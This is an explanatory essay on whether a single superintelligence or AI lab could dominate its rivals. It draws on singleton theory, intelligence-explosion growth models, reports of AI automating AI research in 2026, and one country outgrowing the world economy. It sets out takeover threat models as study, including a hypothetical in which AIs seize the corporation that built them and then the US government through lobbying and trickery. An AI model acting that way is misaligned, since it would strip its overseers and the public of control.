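# Would one superintelligence dominate its rivals, and can the institutions of a world with many be predicted?

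## What it would mean for one superintelligence to dominate

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems acting as one, that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists yet, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports a marked rise in the number of companies that openly aim to build one, including companies founded for that purpose and large ones such as Meta and Alibaba. Researchers disagree about what would follow. The first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, might gain enough of an advantage to eliminate or subordinate every rival, or several superintelligences might coexist, bargain or merge. A world with many of them would also have some kind of social order. It is hard to foresee which of today's institutions, such as property law or a balance of power between states, would survive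 in that world, so a plan that depends on one of them could fail.

### Singletons and decisive advantages

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom used "singleton" for a single decision-making agency at the highest level of a world order. It can stop any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could thwart would qualify. Bostrom thought a moral code could also be a singleton. If its followers favour one another and can detect cheats, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread until it governs the whole world.

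A singleton need not be uniform or oppressive. It could contain many kinds of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal state does, and it could enforce a few background rules so quietly that its inhabitants hardly notice. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. But a bad one would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. This is much weaker than claiming that the first superintelligence will seize the world. "Eventually" sets no date, and a treaty organisation that grew into a world government over three centuries would make the claim true. Part of Bostrom's evidence was unrelated to AI. He pointed to the long historical growth of political organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation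 states and international bodies.

The stronger claim is that one superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to put "complete world domination" within the leader's reach. The leader may never use this advantage. How large a lead it takes depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. A decisive strategic advantage also probably requires more than the ability to destroy, since an AI that could wreck civilisation but would perish in the attempt would not have one.

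An outcome is unipolar if one agent holds the power that shapes the future, and multipolar if several agents do. According to *Paths to singleton*, an essay on the routes from one to the other, a multipolar world can turn into a unipolar one, or singleton, but an established singleton has both the means and the motive to suppress any challenger. If that is right, even a small chance per century of a multipolar world becoming a singleton adds up over time. Bostrom made a more guarded claim about permanence, that a singleton *might* be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies became good enough to prevent internal challenges.

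### What counts as one AI

Software can be copied perfectly, so a company that runs a million instances of a model could be described as having one AI or a million. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably mean human extinction, address this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the book's online supplement. They count any amount of cognitive machinery as a single AI so long as its parts are not in serious competition with one another as the whole expands. By this definition, a million instances that all work toward the same end are one AI.

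On this definition, two copies of the same model can count as two AIs if they serve rival governments and fight over the same resources, and two quite different systems can count as one if they have stopped competing. Identical copies also have conflicting goals if each wants resources for *itself*. *Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same utility function (a ranking of outcomes by how much the agent values them) will coordinate well enough to count as one agent. That assumption seems safe if the function ranks states of the world, but much less safe if it ranks outcomes by how well the particular copy is doing.

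A single AI in this sense may not be a singleton, since it may face an equal. A singleton may also contain many agents that compete under rules none of them can break.

### Who dominates, and what happens to the rivals

An AI might dominate for itself, or a state or company might dominate by using an AI that obeys it. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion partly by this distinction. Those who hold what they call the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build superintelligence to overpower everyone else, and assume that its operators will be able to control it. Those who hold the extinction doctrine agree about how powerful AI will become and how quickly, but expect control to fail and humanity to die out or permanently lose power. The two groups disagree largely about alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals match what its developers or humanity intend.

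The rivals may survive, whoever dominates. Bostrom imagined a leader that uses its technological superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in the fields that matter to its security. Under the dominance doctrine, the leader would use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described a milder version in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). A project with an aligned AI might choose not to rule anybody and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised attempts to build comparable systems.

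Whether a leader eliminates its rivals or contains them matters enormously to the rivals, but it makes fairly little difference to who shapes the future, because the leader sets the terms on which contained rivals live. Containment may also be easier. A leader that only has to keep others away from the means of training powerful AI does not have to destroy their armies, although it must keep watching them indefinitely.

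### How the debate developed

When people talk about one AI pulling ahead, most have in mind a mechanism that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length whether the explosion would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. Their exchange appeared on a blog and later as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving its own capabilities.) Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help to improve one another and which keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. As a real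 case, Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be tools of this kind. Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but within a few years it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, and no small group can supply them all.

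Yudkowsky drew instead on human evolution. Natural selection, working blindly and at a roughly constant pressure, turned early hominid brains into human ones without needing vastly more time or vastly larger brains. Our brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet the change let one species take over the planet. An AI could redesign the machinery it thinks with and then use the improved machinery for the next redesign, which no evolved brain has done.

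Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast one AI would have to grow to dominate. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, took the claim to be that an AI could go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week, and guessed that this meant growing by more than 20 orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky rejected the figure and expected that bringing an AI to the critical point would take some years of work. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he added that his argument would still hold if the explosion lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

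In a summary printed in the same book, Kaj Sotala reports the odds Hanson and Yudkowsky gave that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put them below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%. Because these odds cover only a sudden jump, someone could agree with Hanson and still think that some project might come to dominate visibly, over several years.

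Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider public in 2014, with one chapter on decisive strategic advantage and another on multipolar scenarios. Five years later Kokotajlo examined the possibility that the 2008 odds did not rule out. He granted the gradual picture associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which the future resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that one project might still come to dominate.

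Kokotajlo claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state of the day could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. Kokotajlo put Germany in 1939 roughly 400 Elo points above the whole world of 1910. In chess, where Elo ratings are used, a 400-point gap means winning about 90% of the time. These are guesses, and Kokotajlo claimed no expertise as a historian. If so, a 30-year lead would have been decisive. If everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should also be decisive, and technology projects often have leads of that length.

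A project that keeps its own discoveries secret while reading everyone else's has access to more than any competitor, so the leader would not have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Leaks would not speed up in proportion to research, since the people who leak and spy would be no faster than before. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over at 30% or more.

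Some months later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo identified a serious mistake in this argument, which was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The lead in years is roughly the number of ideas by which the follower trails, divided by the number it gains each year. If a follower trails by 90 ideas and gains 30 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If general progress, most of it public, then speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. The lead required for domination also shrinks tenfold, from 30 years to three, so the leader is no closer to it than before.

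Even if no project shares anything, the leader's head start in time only stays constant, like the three seconds between two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. Kokotajlo concluded that widely spread progress works strongly against a decisive advantage, but still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get one.

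Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company might. Kokotajlo answered that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagined AIs taking over the corporation that built or bought them, and the corporation then taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some trickery. To an outsider this would look like a state dominating through AI, but the AI would actually be in charge.

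### Likely, unlikely or a hard call

People who expect domination usually argue in steps, which Amadori and colleagues reconstruct from public statements. First, AI systems take over AI research. The quality of a developer's best AI then sets the pace of its progress, so any gap between the leader and the rest keeps widening. The leader uses its AI for weapons, missile defence and cyberattack, until it can neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the writers they quote, thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. The whole argument depends on the gap widening, and Kokotajlo's correction shows how easily that step goes wrong when much of the progress is public.

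Others expect several AIs of roughly comparable power to coexist for a long time. They point out that the leading developers are close together and that training a successor model takes months, so a leader would have time for only a few rounds of self-improvement before a rival reached the same level. They also expect coalitions, since a leader that could beat any one opponent may still lose to several at once. The evidence is circumstantial and comes from how companies build AI now. Much of it would no longer apply if an AI could improve itself without lengthy retraining.

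Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "a hard call" whether one superintelligence would dominate. They find it plausible that one AI will make a breakthrough and control the world as the first mover, but they also think several AIs might build a joint successor or fuse their minds. Their position is the easiest to defend, because both of the more confident views rest heavily on guesses about the speed of self-improvement. If nobody can say whether there will be many AIs, a plan for human safety that depends on many AIs struggling to coordinate with one another is unreliable from the start.

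### The links in a takeover

Four things have to happen for one agent, either an AI or a government that commands one, to take over. First, the agent must get a lead. Second, the lead must grow, or at least last, while rivals copy its technology, steal it, or hire people who understand it. Third, the agent must use its technical lead to gain power over its rivals before they catch up. Fourth, it must want to use that power. If each step had a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding would be about 24%. These figures are only an illustration, and someone who expects very fast self-improvement would consider the second and third steps almost certain. A singleton formed by merger or treaty would not require these steps.

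An actor with a decisive advantage may lack the will to use it. This was arguably true of the United States, which alone had nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not try to conquer the world with them. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom contends that many of the things that hold people back in such a position would not hold back an artificial system. Few people would stake all they own on an even chance of doubling it, because the second million matters less to them than the first. An AI that valued every additional unit of resources equally would be indifferent to that bet, and would accept it if the chance of winning were 51%. But an AI need not have such goals. Kokotajlo's review allows that the holder of a decisive advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to try to dominate. For an AI, that would depend on its alignment.

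## How a lead in AI research could grow or fade

A lead might grow before rivals catch up, mainly because AI can do AI research. A developer's models write code, suggest experiments and run them, and some experiments lead to a better way to train or run a model. The developer then builds a successor that does the same research faster or better, so the next improvement comes sooner.

Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop can run through an organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, so no program has to rewrite itself. It also warns that AI doing a growing share of the work does not prove that the loop can sustain itself.

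Ord expects the loop to widen the gap in capability between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. How much the gap widens depends on the shape of the growth curve.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers' capabilities follow the same curve, with one developer a fixed time L behind the other. If the leader's capability at time t is A(t), the follower's is A(t − L), and the leader is ahead by a factor of A(t) / A(t − L).

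Under exponential growth, capability doubles every T months. If the follower is L months behind, the leader's capability at month t is proportional to 2^(t/T) and the follower's to 2^((t − L)/T). The ratio between them is 2^(L/T), which stays constant however capable both become. The exponent is the number of doublings that fit into the lag. With a three-month lag, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, 8 times if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times if it doubles every week, because 13 doublings then fit into the lag.

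Under a power law, capability is proportional to t^n for some fixed n, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is (t / (t − L))^n, which approaches 1 as t grows. If n = 2 and the follower stays the same three months behind, the leader is 1.8 times as capable after one year but only 1.05 times as capable after ten.

Hyperbolic growth has the opposite effect, increasing the leader's relative advantage over time. Capability is proportional to 1/(t* − t), which approaches infinity as the date t* nears. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + L/(t* − t), where L is the follower's lag. With a three-month lag, the ratio is 1.25 a year before t*, 4 a month before and about 90 a day before. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite. The formula might still fit for a while, and capability could increase enormously in that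 time.

In recent economic models, the rate of progress is usually proportional to some power of current capability, so any growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that other formulas give growth that outruns every exponential but always stays finite. Suppose, for example, that capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continued, capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. A developer three months behind would trail by a factor of about 4 after six months, 23 after a year and 850 after two years. A rival can therefore fall very far behind even if capability stays finite, as long as the growth rate keeps rising.

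All of these ratios depend on what A measures. Ord gives the example of chess, where an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. A leader that is "8 times as capable" might get eight times as much research labour out of the same chips, but that would not make it eight times as likely to win a contest with the follower.

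### How many rounds fit into the lead

A small lead becomes a large one only if the doubling time is much shorter than the rival's lag, so each round of improvement must be short or achieve a lot. If a round takes three months, a leader who is three months ahead is one round ahead, and stays one round ahead because the rival's rounds also take three months.

People who made early arguments for a runaway AI tended to assume that each round of improvement would take seconds or hours, because they expected a machine to think at the speed of its processor. Today's language models produce a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words) a second at most. Training causes a longer delay, since the initial training of the most powerful models can occupy large data centres for several months (Eth and Davidson, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). Rounds can be much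 shorter when developers improve the software around a model or adjust an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how much progress these methods can produce.

Ord calls the time each cycle of the loop takes the "generation time", and shows that it matters more than the size of each gain. If every cycle takes at least a day, only a finite number can fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are. A singularity requires cycles that shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. In a toy model from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the infinite series finishes in four years.

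Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between AI generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. Redesigning the software scaffold around a model can take seconds, but the scaffold is a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research, and the gains would probably run out quickly if nothing else changed.

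Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would go through several phases. It would start as a human-paced exponential, speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster exponential once the time between AI generations reaches its minimum, and finally level off. A three-month lead might at first make the leader 1.2 times as capable as the follower. That ratio could climb to 8 if machine-paced research doubles capability every month, then drop back towards 1 when the leader levels off and the follower catches up, so the leader would have a limited time to act.

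But the follower might never catch up if the two systems' capabilities level off at different points. Ord's list of possible limits includes gaps in the training data and weaknesses of the AI that started the process, and these could differ between developers.

### Returns to AI research

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much research each improvement takes. Eth and Davidson estimated this for AI systems that can do every part of AI research on a fixed stock of chips. They define r as the number of times AI software doubles when total cumulative research doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the one before, but the AI workforce is also twice as productive, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. After a first doubling of one month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7,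 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so progress slows.

In this simple model, growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1, exponential if r is exactly 1, and follows a power law if r is below 1. A lead shrinks under a power law, but perhaps too slowly to reassure the follower. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, a developer who automates research three months before a rival would be about five times ahead when the rival automates. The ratio would fall to about 1.7 one year after the leader automated and 1.2 after three years.

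The best data on r come from the research group Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains in several fields with the growth in research effort. Its central estimates were 1.4 for computer vision (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised their best guess to between 1 and 4, because efficiency data leave out new abilities and some of the improvements developers make after the main training. They then lowered it to between about 0.5 and 2, which includes values on both sides of the threshold, because computing power was growing quickly throughout the years the data cover. They put the chance of accelerating progress from software alone at 30% to 60%, assuming that people do nothing to prevent it. A later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence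 explosion be?*, draws heavily on the same underlying estimates, so it is not independent confirmation.

Computing power may be the biggest uncertainty. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the feedback loop of AI improving AI will die out if research labour and computing power are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. A million AI researchers who share one data centre may spend most of their time waiting for results. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that AI researchers could catch errors in advance and stop an experiment once the answer is clear. They could also learn more from small trials, much as OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from earlier models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Eth and Davidson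 acknowledge that past researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of computing, and a fixed stock of chips would allow no new scales.

Training runs could also get shorter. If the first takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into eight months. At 90%, the limit is 20 months. But a developer would have to use some of its efficiency gains for speed instead of capability, and runs could not get shorter than Ord's minimum generation time.

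Other estimates vary widely. The futurist Ramez Naam, who is much more sceptical, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and it reached a singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* separates three loops and gives software about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, chip technology 65% and chip production 80%.

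The software loop is the least likely of the three, but it probably matters most in a contest between developers. This is because a developer can keep a better training method to itself, whereas a chip maker usually sells its improvements to several developers.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond human intelligence. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often levels off. World population was growing so quickly in the mid-twentieth century that a famous 1960 model projected it would become infinite by 2026, but its growth has since slowed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), citing Thorstad, also calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

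Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving only because companies put in far more labour and money. Ideas do get harder to find, but r already includes this effect. Davidson had earlier estimated r for computing hardware at about 7, and Eth and Davidson still consider that acceptable, if somewhat high. Even when ideas become much harder to find, progress can keep its pace if each one adds enough to the supply of researchers. How long this could last is a separate question, and everyone involved agrees that r must eventually fall.

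A single bottleneck can slow the whole research process. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work without limit and the rest not at all, research as a whole runs at most ten times faster. Google's AlphaEvolve system sped up a piece of the code that trains Gemini, Google's main family of models, by 23%. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, this cut total training time by only about 1%. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Even with a tenfold limit, the same lead in time could produce a much larger gap in capability. If capability used to double every year and now doubles ten times as often, a developer three months ahead goes from having 1.2 times its rival's capability to having nearly 6 times.

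Energy, capital and the laws of physics set limits too. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Eth and Davidson agree that there are limits but see no good reason to expect them just above the human level. They estimate that a person uses around 10^24 operations to learn everything up to adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. That leaves a lot of room for more efficient learning.

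Thorstad also observes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence had kept pace with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. Ord's point about scales weakens the chess and Go examples, since a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in playing strength, but it does not obviously weaken the weather example.

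More data may not settle the dispute. Thorstad objects that a well-known argument for an explosion, by the philosopher David Chalmers, generalises from a single moment in the early history of computing. Ord agrees that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

But overtaking a rival requires much less growth than the many orders of magnitude Thorstad argues against. He allows that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. A few quick doublings within a three-month lag might be that small a step.

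### What developers reported in 2026

In 2026, AI took over a rapidly growing share of the work at leading developers. The effect of this shift on the speed of research is harder to see.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in August, up from under 1% in February, by the company's own measure. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

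Claude's research judgement improved as well. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But in August 2026, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* reported that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. If capability had been doubling every year, a developer with a three-month lead would have been 1.2 times as capable as its rival, and a speed-up of less than two would raise that ratio to 1.4 at most.

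Another measure suggests a similar change. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete on its own. The Next Web reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. At the newer rate, an AI three months ahead of a rival can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long, up from about 1.3 times. Ord warns against reading too much into this measure, because an AI could reach unlimited task lengths just by becoming perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

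Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found no significant overall speed-up in AI research in its October report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, according to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. An internal index that combines 92 tests rose by 0.118 points per month from the start of April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. The finding about research speed comes from a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists, which could easily have missed a modest effect.

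In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for the faster pace of Gemini's development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He gave no figure for the size of the effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). His claim need not contradict the October report, because AI assistance can contribute to progress without causing a visible change in a noisy index, and something may have changed in the weeks between.

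Present speed-ups may be a poor guide to later ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models growth that begins to amplify itself when the research system crosses a stability threshold, whatever its level of intelligence. In this model, the threshold depends on factors such as the delay between research and deployment and how quickly the easy discoveries run out. In a report that Gladstone AI published in October, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind expected that, unless governments slowed it down, full recursive self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months, or sooner. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, so that outsiders could at least see whether these are getting shorter.

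### How rivals catch up and how leaders stay ahead

The calculations above treat the lag as fixed, but rivals can shorten it and leaders can lengthen it. The lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. Outsiders can measure it only for models that companies have released. Among released models, positions can shift within months. Google had been behind, but the four Gemini models it released in the second half of 2026 helped it compete more effectively with OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, according to Mint.

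A follower can catch up most easily by imitating the leader. It can read published papers and study a rival's products, and knowing that something is possible helps it decide where to look. Hiring a rival's researchers brings practical knowledge that papers leave out, including which experiments failed. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which can transfer much of the stronger model's behaviour without repeating the original research. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computers can run and modify the models.

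A rival can close a gap almost overnight by stealing the leader's model weights. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If capability doubles every month, a thief who cuts a three-month lag to two weeks reduces the leader's advantage from a factor of 8 to about 1.4. But stealing weights does not give the thief the skills or computing power to train the next model, so the gap may reopen unless the thief can keep stealing.

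Leaders can protect a lead by keeping their best models to themselves. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in a video about Argon that the company would be a couple of models ahead by the time the video came out. Outsiders cannot distil an unreleased model or use it for their own research, while its owner can put thousands of copies to work. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that in August Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. With monthly doubling, secrecy that stretches a three-month lag to five months raises the ratio between leader and follower from 8 to 32. But the company gives up revenue from customers while it withholds a model.

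Copying may not speed up along with research, as Kokotajlo argued about leaks and spying. Suppose a follower needs three months to hire the right people, or to steal a method and get it working. If capability doubles every year, the method is only slightly out of date by then, but if it doubles every week, the leader's capability has doubled 13 times. So copying would do less to narrow the lead when the leader was improving fastest. But the follower would have capable AI of its own, and might copy faster by using it to reverse-engineer the leader's products or look for holes in its security.

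## How one economy could outgrow the rest

A leader might dominate without attacking anyone if its economy grew faster than all the others for long enough to make them negligible by comparison. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could do this. He calls the work speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would go to war to stop the leader.

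### Why a larger economy might grow faster

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about once every 30 years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed, as it does between two AI developers.

Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. The term here covers AI and robots that can do people's physical and mental work. Today a rich country can spend its output on more machines, but it cannot manufacture more workers. With AGI it could, and those workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers.

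This loop makes growth fast but doesn't necessarily make it accelerate. A country that doubles its factories, robots and mines roughly doubles its output, so each doubling takes about as long as the last. Growth accelerates if the larger workforce also does more research, because one good idea can improve every factory at once. Doubling the workers and machines then more than doubles output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that growth generally becomes explosive under these conditions in standard models of research-driven growth. Davidson and colleagues add that higher output pays for more research. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to build more machines would dramatically raise growth by themselves, whereas automating research alone might not.

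Davidson illustrates the result with hyperbolic growth, in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If output starts at Y₀, after t years it is Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where k is a constant. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, with initial growth rates of 3% and 2%. Their outputs are 150 and 67 after 20 years, 600 and 100 after 30 years, and 6,000 and 118 after 33 years. By then, the larger economy's share of total output has risen from 60% to 98%.

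One economy can outgrow the rest even if its lead in years stays the same. Davidson gives the example of a country whose output is 50% larger than a rival's. At today's growth rate of about 3%, it is 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead if both follow the same path. Once output doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the rival's. This assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader.

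Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, and even in that scenario they expected growth of only 3.5%, according to a summary of the paper. At that rate output doubles every 20 years. These forecasts do not directly contradict Davidson, because AI in the rapid scenario outperforms people at many tasks but is far from replacing them at all tasks.

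"Weak links", the wider economy's version of the bottlenecks in AI research, are a more direct challenge. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's finding that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every weak link in production. The paper suggests that the last weak link may be checking the AI's work. If people still had to do this, a country could lead in AI for years without its economy outgrowing the others.

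### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

The calculations above treat each country as a closed economy. But countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so the relevant size is the bloc's. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while the others continued to trade with one another, their bloc would have the remaining 75% and would outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc can outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States would struggle to reach half by bargaining, because the others would know that without a deal its share would shrink towards zero.

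A lead in AI might raise one country's share of world output above half. Davidson's precedent is Britain, whose share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would rise from 25% to about 72%. The same growth would raise China's share from 20% to two-thirds. Britain's rise shows that a relative gain of this size is possible, but it took 400 years, starting long before the industrial revolution. Because Britain's share was still only 8% at the end, its rise doesn't show that a country can reach a majority this way.

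An alliance might not need to grow faster than the rest of the world to produce more than it. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together already produce about 50.5% of world output, though they would lose that majority if Australia alone left.

### Supply chains and copying

No country makes everything it needs to keep growing. The United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the most advanced chips, and to build its own it would have to rediscover what ASML learned over decades. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if output was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It could also use the threat of a break to negotiate better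 terms, or reduce its dependence gradually so that its output never fell.

Equal losses are a simplifying assumption. A country that lost access to ASML could fall much further than the countries that kept it, and might lose its majority before growth repaired the damage. The risk is smaller for an alliance that includes the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

Davidson finds it much harder to answer the objection that other countries could copy the leader. Copying is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century, and followers can copy many things besides AI methods. Anyone who buys a robot or a phone can take it apart to learn how it works, and Davidson thinks it unrealistic to stop other countries from obtaining a few.

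The leader's own companies would spread the technology too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so a US company with superintelligent AI could earn a lot by selling its services abroad. Davidson imagines US systems telling German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation, also in Germany. US companies might keep much of the profit, particularly if one of them had a monopoly, but the robots and the experience of making them would be in Germany.

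To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that enrich both US companies and the country. A company that sells a robot abroad receives the whole price, but the resulting loss of US dominance is spread over the whole country, so each company has good reason to sell. Davidson thinks a ban would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and that many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies for the sake of dominance. Such an effort is more likely if a small group seizes power in the United States, or if the United States and its allies decide to outgrow authoritarian countries. Existing export controls on AI chips are a step toward outgrowing those countries. Davidson is unsure whether copying would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

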